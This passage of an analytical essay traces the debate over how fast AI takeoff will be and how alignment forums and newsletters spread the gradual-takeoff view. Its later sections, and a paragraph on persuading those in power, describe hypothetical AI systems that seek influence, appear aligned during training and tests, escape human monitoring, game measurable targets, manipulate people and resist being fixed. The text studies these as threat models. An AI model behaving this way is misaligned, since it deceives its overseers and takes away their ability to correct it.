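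Another commenter calculated from Ngo's figures that Christiano's reply had an 85% chance of failing, since both claims have to be true and 0.5 × 0.3 is 0.15. That calculation treats the claims as independent, but Ngo considered them closely connected. If they aren't independent, his figures allow any chance of failure from 70% to 100%. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The debate had by then gone through several rounds of argument and reply, and with each round he became less sure that it still addressed the right question.

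If Christiano's reply fails, the chimpanzee comparison is evidence again, but it seems to justify only a small change in view because it is a single analogy from biology. Ngo doubted that even a complete answer would change much safety work, because Christiano's "slow" takeoff was already far faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Losing control before the economy speeds up

Kokotajlo next challenged Christiano's doubling test. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control. But the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so there is no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

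Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and replacing many workers, which requires AI to be cheaper than people. One very clever AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser. Conquest can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad goals might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade those in power that the existing safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid.

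Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output stayed roughly on its old path until about 1850. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to a much faster industrial revolution. On this reading of history, much of the conquest in such a takeoff would come before growth accelerated.

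Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed of a takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return. By this standard, a takeoff is slower if there have been warning shots (serious but recoverable accidents), the leading AI systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several projects are near the front, and the world has already become strange. He described two cases in which this definition and Christiano's test give opposite answers.

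In one case, weaker AI is profitable, everybody is worried and many projects compete, but new products take years to spread. After people have lost control, economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test and a slow one by Kokotajlo's. In the other case, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although people have little warning.

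According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products and could put them to use before much better versions arrived. He also objected to the colonial comparison. Neither of them had data on how quickly advanced AI would spread through an economy. Although Kokotajlo's argument didn't imply that AI itself would improve suddenly, it gave even people who were confident of gradual progress good reason not to rely on economic statistics for a warning.

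### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts had only begun its search for historical jumps when Grace wrote in 2018, but had greatly expanded it by April 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept updating, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

The researchers again measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracted the time that had actually passed. If a figure had been rising by two a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain would normally have taken a hundred years, so the discontinuity was 95 years. The project recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". Grace then judged which jumps were "robust", meaning they clearly broke with the earlier trend and didn't just look large because the data were patchy.

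AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, people they knew, a bounty they offered, and searches for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. About fifty suggestions still awaited full investigation. Because the researchers weren't trying to choose typical technologies, the results give a loose upper limit on how often similar technologies jump.

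The project found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
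| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
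| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, so there is about a one-in-seven chance that a technology passed a randomly chosen level of performance during such a jump. This second figure is more useful for AI, because people want to know whether AI will pass human level suddenly, not whether it will jump in a particular year.

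Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias towards jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that twelve had a "big" discontinuity. He based these judgments mostly on a quick reading of Wikipedia articles. He guessed that a third of the twelve would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives four out of fifty, or 8%. For AI, he raised the estimate to about 30% because of what he already knew about the field, but admitted that he had no principled method for doing so. An AI Impacts researcher commented on the post that some of his categories, such as robotics, were so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere.

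These figures support a starting estimate of roughly one in ten that a technology will cross an important level in a large jump. For anyone who had taken the "very low" base rate from 2018 to mean one in a hundred, that is a substantial shift towards expecting fast takeoff. Gradual progress is still more likely, before considering anything specific to AI.

The pattern of jumps gave Christiano some support. Jumps were most common in single features of a product that people value but aren't mainly trying to maximise, such as a ship's size. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in the 16 trends of this kind and 0.7 in the other 22. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The size of its jump also depends on the curve the researchers chose. Warship sizes had been growing faster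 and faster, and if ship size in general was following the same curve, the jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

Transatlantic flight fits his argument less well. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't go nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Planes improved for another sixteen years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When they had the range, they were about four times faster than ships. Smooth progress in speed and range produced a sudden jump in something people cared about. Grace noted that people could have predicted a similar jump with missiles by watching the trends. An AI that needs several abilities before it can do a job might follow the same pattern.

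Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* doubted that the exercise was useful, because a few specialists may see steady progress on a graph while everyone else is taken by surprise. The development of large ships may have been continuous for the people who built them, but it wasn't for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns or for the Aztecs. The objection means that a low count of jumps is poor evidence that governments and the public will see powerful AI coming, though it doesn't affect the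 count itself.

### The doubling test applied to the past

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) also examined whether world output had ever failed Christiano's test, by doubling within n years without first having doubled within 4n years. It reports two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in as little as 24,000 years. Records for that period are sparse, so the researchers extrapolated backwards from the growth rate at the end of the previous period. At that rate, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

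The earlier exception coincides roughly with the beginning of farming. People often compare AI with the arrival of farming and with the industrial revolution. By Christiano's test, farming appears to have been a fast takeoff and the industrial revolution a slow one, so a fast takeoff can't fairly be called unprecedented. But two cases, one reconstructed from very rough estimates, aren't enough to estimate a probability, and they should hardly have changed the mind of anyone who already gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

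### Go, chess and image recognition

Only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends were about AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. *Historic trends in chess AI* describes steady gains between 1984 and 2018, with a jump of about four years in 2008. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped set off the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered just two years. Two examples should have made people only slightly more confident that AI progress is smooth.

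Go was the most debated case. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Yudkowsky's interpretation that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology. On this view, an older program with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights might have much less than 95% of the ability. This directly challenged Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have only slightly less impact.

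People who expected gradual progress pointed to the longer history of computer Go and to the resources DeepMind had used. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best players. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. One commenter on Sempere's post attributed any jump by AlphaGo to a sudden increase in investment, which is easier to foresee than a new idea.

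The best way to settle this would have been to measure the jump in Go performance after adjusting for hardware. AI Impacts had asked for this in a list of research projects, quoted by Sempere in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, and had called it particularly important. The finished study of 38 trends didn't include Go.

Even a large jump would have been a weak test of Christiano's view. He expected smooth progress where many well-funded groups compete to make something useful, and few groups had spent heavily on Go before DeepMind. AlphaGo was a reason to worry somewhat more about neglected problems that a rich company suddenly takes up, but it was much weaker evidence about an industry where rival companies already spend as much as they can. AlphaZero supported Soares's point that a redesigned system can learn much faster than its predecessor, but it was also weak evidence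 about such an industry, because it was built for board games.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). These regularities are known as scaling laws. A few months later, the company introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could write convincing prose and attempt many tasks from a few examples.

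Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump. One considered it an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had made the model bigger and the loss had continued to fall as predicted. Another thought people should instead ask how far and how quickly GPT-3 had moved beyond the best existing model. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing NLG, which was a few months older. Sempere thought this might have broken the trend in model size.

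The loss also doesn't measure what a model can do. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could be exactly on trend in predicting text and still be a jump in reasoning or writing computer code, though this person doubted that it was. For example, suppose a task has twenty steps, a model must get all of them right, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves its errors.

| Computing power | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
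|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

The error rate halves every time, but the model is almost useless for the first two rows and succeeds more often than not by the last. To predict when the model would become useful, developers would need to know the number of steps in the task as well as the error rate. Later studies of language models found some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a reason the economic effects might be smoother. People can do the steps that an AI gets wrong, so a system may be worth paying for long before it can finish a job alone.

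Scaling laws should have made people considerably more confident that the loss of the next few models would be predictable. They were also evidence against the idea that language models needed a "secret sauce" to keep improving. They were much weaker evidence about whether useful abilities would grow smoothly, and almost no evidence about whether world output would double over four years before it doubled in one.

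A large enough increase in spending could also move a developer far up the curve at once. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later analysis of historical cases, suggested that AI might resemble big ships and buildings, which are mostly larger versions of existing things. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Grace had found more than twice as many discontinuities in the sizes of objects as in the average trend.

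The commenter who considered GPT-3 continuous had estimated how large a jump in spending could be. A secret American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times the roughly $100 million spent on the largest AI projects of the time. But the computing power used in the largest training runs had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, and at that rate it would grow ten-thousandfold in slightly under four years. By AI Impacts' measure, even a jump of this size would be too small to count as a discontinuity. The commenter took this as a reason to expect smooth progress. But the measure offers little reassurance when the trend is this steep, because the rest of the world would still have to deal with almost four years of AI progress at once.

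## How the Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter spread the view

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog and copied a short version from Facebook to LessWrong as *Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018). Readers left 68 comments on the LessWrong post, some long afterwards. Several commenters described how the argument had changed their minds, so the thread is the most direct evidence of its effect.

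### Readers' reactions to "Takeoff speeds"

Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, had usually heard people mention slow takeoff with a vague implication that ordinary institutions would cope and nobody needed to worry. He called Christiano's version the most useful framing he had found, because in it the world is already going crazy before the most powerful AI arrives. He wasn't sure he was convinced, and he still expected recursive self-improvement to change the shape of the growth curve. Someone replied that economic growth already contains a feedback loop, in which more output funds better technology and better technology raises output, so self-improving AI might be just one more kind of better technology.

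Another reader reported moving towards the continuous takeoff view, mainly because of the section on chimpanzees. This reader had also assumed that people who expected a slow takeoff underestimated how powerful AI could become, but now saw that someone could expect both a slow takeoff and very powerful AI.

One prominent reader thought gradual takeoff less likely after reading Christiano's essay. He already knew Christiano's basic view and had expected such a careful essay to persuade him more than it did. His response was reasonable. Suppose he had thought gradual takeoff 60% likely and expected the essay to be either strong or weak, with equal probability. If a strong essay would raise his estimate to 70%, a weak one should lower it to 50%. If a weak essay would instead leave him at 60%, his estimate would rise on average, so he should have raised it before reading. Christiano accepted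 this reasoning and replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

More reactions came in late 2019, when LessWrong asked its users to nominate the best posts of 2018. One nominator wrote that the post had moved them "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though "from a position of ignorance". Another said it had changed how they talked about the period before AGI, but gave much of the credit to Arnold's graph. A third called the arguments one of the most important pieces of conceptual progress in safety for several years and said they had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly".

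That last remark is the strongest testimony for Christiano's influence, but it doesn't include who the people were or what they had believed before. The individual reports are more informative, but there are very few, and people whose opinions stayed the same had less reason to comment. The nominator who started from ignorance was forming a first opinion rather than giving up a belief in fast takeoff.

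### LessWrong's yearly review

LessWrong's moderators already "curated" a few posts for extra attention. *The LessWrong 2018 Review* added a slower way to identify posts of lasting value. Users nominated posts in November 2019, wrote reviews in December and voted in January. The moderators planned to use the results to choose the contents of a book, and offered prizes for the best posts and reviews. Users had written more than 2,000 posts in 2018, so the selection greatly narrowed what a newcomer would be likely to read.

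Christiano's post came fourth out of 75, and third among the posts about AI. But only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, according to the *2018 Review* results, and most posts received votes from ten to twenty people. Two or three moderately strong votes could move a post about ten places. The organisers also failed to shuffle the list for the first half of the voting period and accidentally gave users some free negative votes. They thought these mistakes had small effects and that the posts at the very top were unlikely to be far from their correct places.

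A high rank didn't necessarily mean that voters agreed with Christiano. One reviewer judged the post sound because it was charitable to people who disagreed, and considered its claims closer to opinions. The reviewer also thought it too hard for outsiders to follow and would have left it off the list of best posts. Voters evidently valued good writing from both sides of the institutional divide. The two AI posts that finished above Christiano's were "Embedded Agents", by two MIRI researchers, and "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky's defence of MIRI's approach.

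The following year, Christiano's "What failure looks like", which describes a loss of control without a sudden jump, ranked first among experienced users in the *2019 Review*. This time 88 people voted. His two high finishes show that a core of active users thought his work worth preserving, and the reviews kept it in front of new readers long after a forum post would normally have been forgotten.

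### The Alignment Forum

When Christiano's post appeared, MIRI ran the main website for technical discussion of alignment. On 29 October 2018, the team behind LessWrong replaced it with the AI Alignment Forum. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that the team wanted to give specialists a place to talk without shutting out newcomers, so they connected the forum to LessWrong, which had different rules.

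Only members could post directly on the Alignment Forum. It started with 50 to 100 members, mostly from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the developers said the number would grow slowly. Everything members wrote there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Members could promote an outsider's post or comment to the Alignment Forum. An outsider whose work was promoted often and earned enough votes from members became a candidate for membership.

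These limits gave a small group considerable power over what counted as part of the professional discussion. One researcher later warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club because membership depended so much on trust. A person who handled applications said one way to get in was to have a name the reviewer already recognised from good alignment work.

The limits didn't obviously favour gradual takeoff, since MIRI's researchers were members too. The forum opened with three series of introductory posts, one by MIRI researchers, one by Christiano and one compiled by Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley. None was mainly about takeoff speed. But the forum replaced a site that had belonged to MIRI, and newcomers now found Christiano's and Shah's approaches to alignment alongside MIRI's.

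The forum's members also wanted technical work more than forecasts, and for most of them takeoff was background to that work. Before the launch, the developers surveyed people they had invited to the trial version, and 34 replied. Respondents rated how often they wanted to see each kind of content on a five-point scale, where 2 meant every three or four months and 4 meant every week or two. Theoretical alignment research scored 4.4. Informal discussion of core questions about advanced AI, which might include takeoff, scored 3.3, and ordinary AGI forecasting scored 2.2.

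### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah sent the first issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018, about six weeks after "Takeoff speeds" appeared. It had 889 subscribers after a year and more than 2,600 by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. Shah estimated in 2019 that even if most of the field's technical and policy researchers subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889. He picked 25 subscribers at random to find out who the rest were, but mostly couldn't tell why those he didn't know had signed up.

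Each newsletter item normally paired a summary of a paper or post with an opinion, usually Shah's own. He wanted the longer summaries to be good enough that most people wouldn't need to read the original. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because authors tend to oversell their own work and a researcher who wasn't involved can put it in context. This worked less well when he summarised his own posts, and he worried that they weren't getting a fresh perspective.

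In the first year, just over half of the subscribers typically opened an issue, and between 10% and 15% clicked on a link. With 889 subscribers, that is around 450 people and roughly 90 to 130 people respectively. Some would already have read the originals, but many readers probably saw only Shah's summary and opinion of a piece. One reader wrote that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new work. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* also covered two years of research, so people catching up on the field could easily get most of their picture of it from him.

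After a year of writing the newsletter, Rohin Shah noted that nearly everyone in the field was reading it. He saw a risk that they might all come to believe something because it had appeared there, then become overconfident because everyone else believed it too. This is an information cascade, in which people treat one another's agreement as independent evidence even though it all comes from one source. He wasn't very worried, because each issue contained so much that a single idea was unlikely to take over. He thought only a "big" idea that he repeated often could do that, such as his general opposition to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety. But he believed their approach was still quite common among researchers, and he doubted that people already in the field would drop it just because their colleagues had.

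Shah could easily have missed a cascade, because he received so little feedback. Apart from one colleague's comments, he received a comment on the newsletter's content perhaps once every three or four weeks. He wondered whether readers agreed with him, already knew what he was telling them, or just used the newsletter as a reading list. One reader suggested that he got little feedback because he avoided strongly negative opinions and so rarely gave anyone an urgent reason to correct him. The reader also said it would help to see the summaries before publication. Shah later posted planned summaries under forum posts, where the posts' authors could object.

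These are the issues whose headlines bear most directly on takeoff or the arguments around it:

| Issue | Subject of the headline | Comments on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | How arguments for AI risk have changed over time | 4 |
| 80 | Why AI risk might be solved without extra effort | 95 |
| 97 | Whether history contains large, robust discontinuities | 0 |
| 105 | The economic trajectory of humanity | 3 |
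| 108 | Why people should scrutinise arguments for AI risk | 6 |
| 121 | Forecasts of transformative AI based on biology | 5 |
| 146 | Stories of how people might fail to prevent a catastrophe | 1 |
| 154 | Economic growth theory and transformative AI | 0 |
| 171 | Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists" | 1 |

Shah gave descriptive titles to the 120 issues from number 54 onwards. None contains "takeoff", and only the one for issue 97 mentions discontinuities. Titles are a crude measure, since each issue also covered many other pieces, but these don't suggest that Shah was campaigning for gradual takeoff. Issue 97 featured Grace's search for historical jumps, in which she found more than she expected, and that would have been an odd headline for someone promoting gradual takeoff.

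### The AI Impacts interviews

Shah linked gradual takeoff to optimism most explicitly in issue 80. Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarised four interviews that AI Impacts had conducted in 2019 with Christiano, Hanson, the researcher Adam Gleave and Shah himself. (Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the far future.) Shah found that all four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier to work on as people learned more about powerful AI, and expected mainstream machine learning researchers to try to solve it.

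Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even if longtermists did nothing more about it, mainly because he expected people to see problems in advance and fix them. Nobody, he reasoned, wants to build an AI that pursues the wrong goals. He also expected AI systems to become easier to understand for a while, as they learned to use the same concepts as people. He thought even systems ten times as intelligent as humans would probably still use concepts people could understand, and could help with whatever came next.

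He worried less than most researchers about companies or countries racing one another. Moving slightly faster would give a developer a little more power but slightly raise the risk of extinction. He thought this was a bad trade for everyone, so the stable outcome was for all developers to be cautious. He would worry more if a small lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Shah himself said that all of these arguments are quite weak if takeoff is discontinuous. In that case, people couldn't fix problems they never saw coming, an AI might pass quickly through the stage at which people could understand it, and a small lead might be worth almost any risk. He left only one argument off this list, that AI systems trained by trial and error look more like bundles of useful habits than single-minded pursuers of a goal. He put the chance of doom at 70% if there were a sudden jump, but he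 was much less sure of this number than of his others because he found such a world very confusing to think about.

These two figures limit how likely he could have thought a sudden jump was. If p is its probability, it contributes 0.7 × p to the total risk, which can't exceed the overall 10%:

0.7 × p ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.14

Shah could therefore have put the chance of a jump at no more than about one in seven, even if he thought a gradual takeoff carried no risk. Someone who accepted the rest of his reasoning but put the chance of a jump at one in three would have to put the total risk at 23% or more. The numbers were rough, but this one disagreement could account for most of the difference between Shah's risk estimate and a pessimist's.

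When Shah reread the interview about five months later, he thought he had put the emphasis in the wrong place. Most of his optimism came from two general considerations: that people would get warning signs the machine learning community wouldn't ignore, and that the arguments for AI risk had gaps. Only the first depends on takeoff speed, because people need time to notice warning signs.

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve this. He thought the argument for doom had to get past many "saving throws", any one of which might prevent disaster. For example, there might be no real problem, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Commenters pointed out that his figure was not a probability of disaster. Christiano was weighting possible worlds by how much value they could contain, which gives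 little weight to worlds that are probably doomed anyway. One commenter compared this to falling from a 90-storey building, where you will almost certainly die but most of the expected value is in the few cases where a net is waiting below. A reader who remembered only "10%" from the newsletter would have been misled, and this sort of error can spread through a field that relies on summaries.

Gleave saw little reason to expect a jump because AI seemed to be progressing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. Hanson expected progress to be so incremental that powerful AI might be centuries away, and thought perhaps a hundred people should be working on its risks. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, but objected that if a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, are needed for almost every task, AI will "suddenly" start beating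 humans at many tasks once those abilities reach roughly human level. This objection appeared in the newsletter's opinions, so a reader who skipped them would have thought Shah more committed to smooth progress than he was.

AI Impacts chose optimistic people for the four interviews, so the interviews don't show what the field as a whole believed. They also weren't four independent opinions on takeoff, because Hanson, Christiano and AI Impacts had all publicly argued against expecting a sudden jump, and Shah both gave an interview and summarised the results.

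Readers did argue with this issue, which drew 95 comments, while the other eight issues in the table drew 20 between them. In one long exchange, a commenter imagined a laboratory spending $1 billion on a single automated search for better neural network designs and happening to find AGI. Shah asked why nobody would have tried a $10 million search first, and why the $1 billion search would do so much better than all the earlier ones. He thought a sudden jump required a design so fragile that any slight change would break it, and that a search that proceeds by small improvements was unlikely to find one. The commenter replied that a search can get lucky, and that the designs it tried just before the successful one might be almost as good but also new. Shah said he needed a reason to think this was likely, not just possible, and neither persuaded the other during the exchange.

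### Whether the channels changed minds

Nobody seems to have collected the information at the time that would show whether the forum or the newsletter changed opinions. This would include what researchers believed about takeoff in early 2018 and what the same people believed a year or two later. If regular readers had changed their views more than colleagues who read little of either, and had done so soon after the relevant posts, that would be good evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had started with similar views.

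Neither channel started the shift. "Takeoff speeds" appeared several weeks before Shah sent his first issue and eight months before the Alignment Forum opened. The reader who moved away from Christiano's view had known it before the essay appeared, and Grace complained in 2018 that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. At least part of the change had happened by the middle of 2019, when Shah used the headline of issue 59 to report how the arguments for AI risk had changed.

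Close observers of the field also gave different impressions that year of how far it had shifted. In his interview, Hanson said many researchers were distancing themselves from the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. Shah had written in the spring that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's approach was still quite common. Both could be right, since a researcher might reject the sudden explosion but keep much of the rest of that approach.

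LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably had an effect that the private conversations couldn't, because so many of the people involved read and posted there. Everyone could see when a reply was missing, as SoerenMind had. A researcher who was unsure of the arguments could also see that colleagues took gradual takeoff seriously, and could plan work around it without defending the choice from scratch. This would help a working assumption spread even if few people changed their probabilities. However, this is an inference from how the sites worked, and few if any researchers reported it.

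The newsletter's effect is hard to separate from that of the posts it summarised. Readers who said they had changed their minds credited Christiano's arguments, but someone who first read those arguments in Shah's summary might not remember doing so. Subscriber numbers are weak evidence of the newsletter's influence, because most subscribers weren't safety researchers and some may have subscribed because they already agreed with Shah. New researchers with different assumptions could also have shifted the balance of opinion without anyone changing their mind.

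In a comment on issue 80 of the newsletter, Shah wrote that over the previous week he had become less optimistic about preventing dangerous races between developers, mostly through talking to people at the Future of Humanity Institute. This change is on record only because he happened to mention it, and other researchers must have had many similar conversations about takeoff that none of them wrote down.

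## Failure scenarios without a sudden jump, 2019–2021

Researchers who no longer expected a sudden jump in AI ability needed a new account of what could go wrong. Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at the Future of Humanity Institute, used *Superintelligence* as an example to explain how heavily the older case had relied on the jump.

A jump is the simplest way for a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The treacherous turn is also harder to imagine without a jump, because weaker AIs would presumably have tried to hide their bad goals earlier and failed. Gradual progress would also let developers fix mistakes by trial and error, as Barnett argued the same year. Adamczewski concluded that the book's case for a probable catastrophe depended on a jump. This was slightly too strong, since a developer with a short lead might gain a decisive advantage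 in a gradual but very steep takeoff, as Kokotajlo argued later that year.

Shah, commenting on Adamczewski's post, pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and its nearest rival. But people could also lose control because of the gap between AI in general and themselves, which can grow smoothly. A smoothly growing gap doesn't explain why nobody would correct the systems while they were still weak. Shah thought people might notice a fault early, find it hard to fix, and keep using the system because it was still useful. Another commenter was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. In a faster one, accidents might get worse for decades while some countries banned AI research and others sped it up.

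In January 2019, Ngo noticed that people at a conference gave very different reasons for working on AI safety. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) listed at least six, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. He warned that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, its members may be defending a belief they don't want to give up. But he also thought people worrying about nuclear weapons in the 1930s would have had equally mixed reasons and would have been right to worry. Someone who had taken part in the early discussions replied that many of the "new" arguments had been around from the start, but that people had rarely written them up. Ngo later decided that several of his six were parts of one argument.

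Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, was concerned that donors had given millions of dollars and many people had changed careers because of the older arguments. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supported further growth of the field, but he wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would tell people to leave other good work for it.

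Gradual takeoff also makes it less clear what anyone can usefully do in advance. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of a later report by Ngo, includes the point that changing the goals of the first advanced AI would matter enormously if that AI soon ruled the world. If many generations of AI gradually take over the economy instead, the effect of that change is much harder to predict.

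### Optimising what people can measure

Christiano had published an answer two months before Adamczewski's analysis. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two scenarios that might follow if people never learn to build AI that tries to do what they intend. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in them was new.

Christiano based one failure scenario on the limits of trial and error. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expected it to improve people's ability to reach measurable goals much faster than their ability to reach other goals. For example, a campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

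Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. Better patrols could cut the figure by 10%, and discouraging victims from reporting crimes could cut it by 50%. A weak system that can only adjust patrol routes does some good. A stronger system that searches every possible policy finds that discouraging reports lowers the figure more.

At first people notice such problems and improve the measure, perhaps by surveying victims. But as society gets more complicated, improving the measures becomes too hard for people, so they give that job to AI as well and judge it by measurable results. Companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers persuade investors who want to do good with their money that they are doing so. Countries that slow down fall behind. Because people really do get richer for a while, they may never agree that anything has gone wrong. Christiano called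 this "going out with a whimper".

No AI in this scenario has to leap ahead of the others. The scenario also addresses the point about trial and error, because people keep correcting their mistakes, but only those that their measures reveal.

Christiano said less about why people couldn't reverse the process later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, noted that humans survive in this story, so it is an existential catastrophe only if the bad state of affairs becomes permanent. Sam Clarke spent about 70 hours on the question and described five ways this might happen:

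- Organisations that refuse to use the AI fall behind those that use it.
- People who profit from the AI lobby against restrictions.
- Rising incomes make it unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the AI.
- The AI systems themselves oppose attempts to fix them.

Shah thought dependence on AI and opposition from it mattered most. He also liked one of Clarke's historical comparisons, the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because other chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The comparison illustrates well how a society can lose control through choices that each seem sensible. But the British arrived with their own interests and the support of an army, and anyone applying the comparison to AI has to explain where the equivalents would come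 from.

### Training that selects for influence-seeking systems

In Christiano's other story, training tries out a huge number of possible ways to behave and keeps those that score well. Once AI systems understand the world well enough, some might seek influence. Those systems would score well too, because doing what the developers want is a good way to get influence. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a system isn't seeking influence, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

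Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking systems would appear. They might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence and only a narrow range of goals would match the intended one. But developers improve AI in small steps, so they might get a system with roughly the right goals before any system was clever enough to benefit from pretending to have them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

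Tests could make the problem worse, because if developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Humans can catch an influence-seeking system only while they understand more than it does. Once they need AI systems to do the monitoring, those systems might seek influence too.

For years, the AI systems gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. People know there is some danger, but they can't tell how much, and prevention is expensive. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a larger warning shot that would lead them to act.

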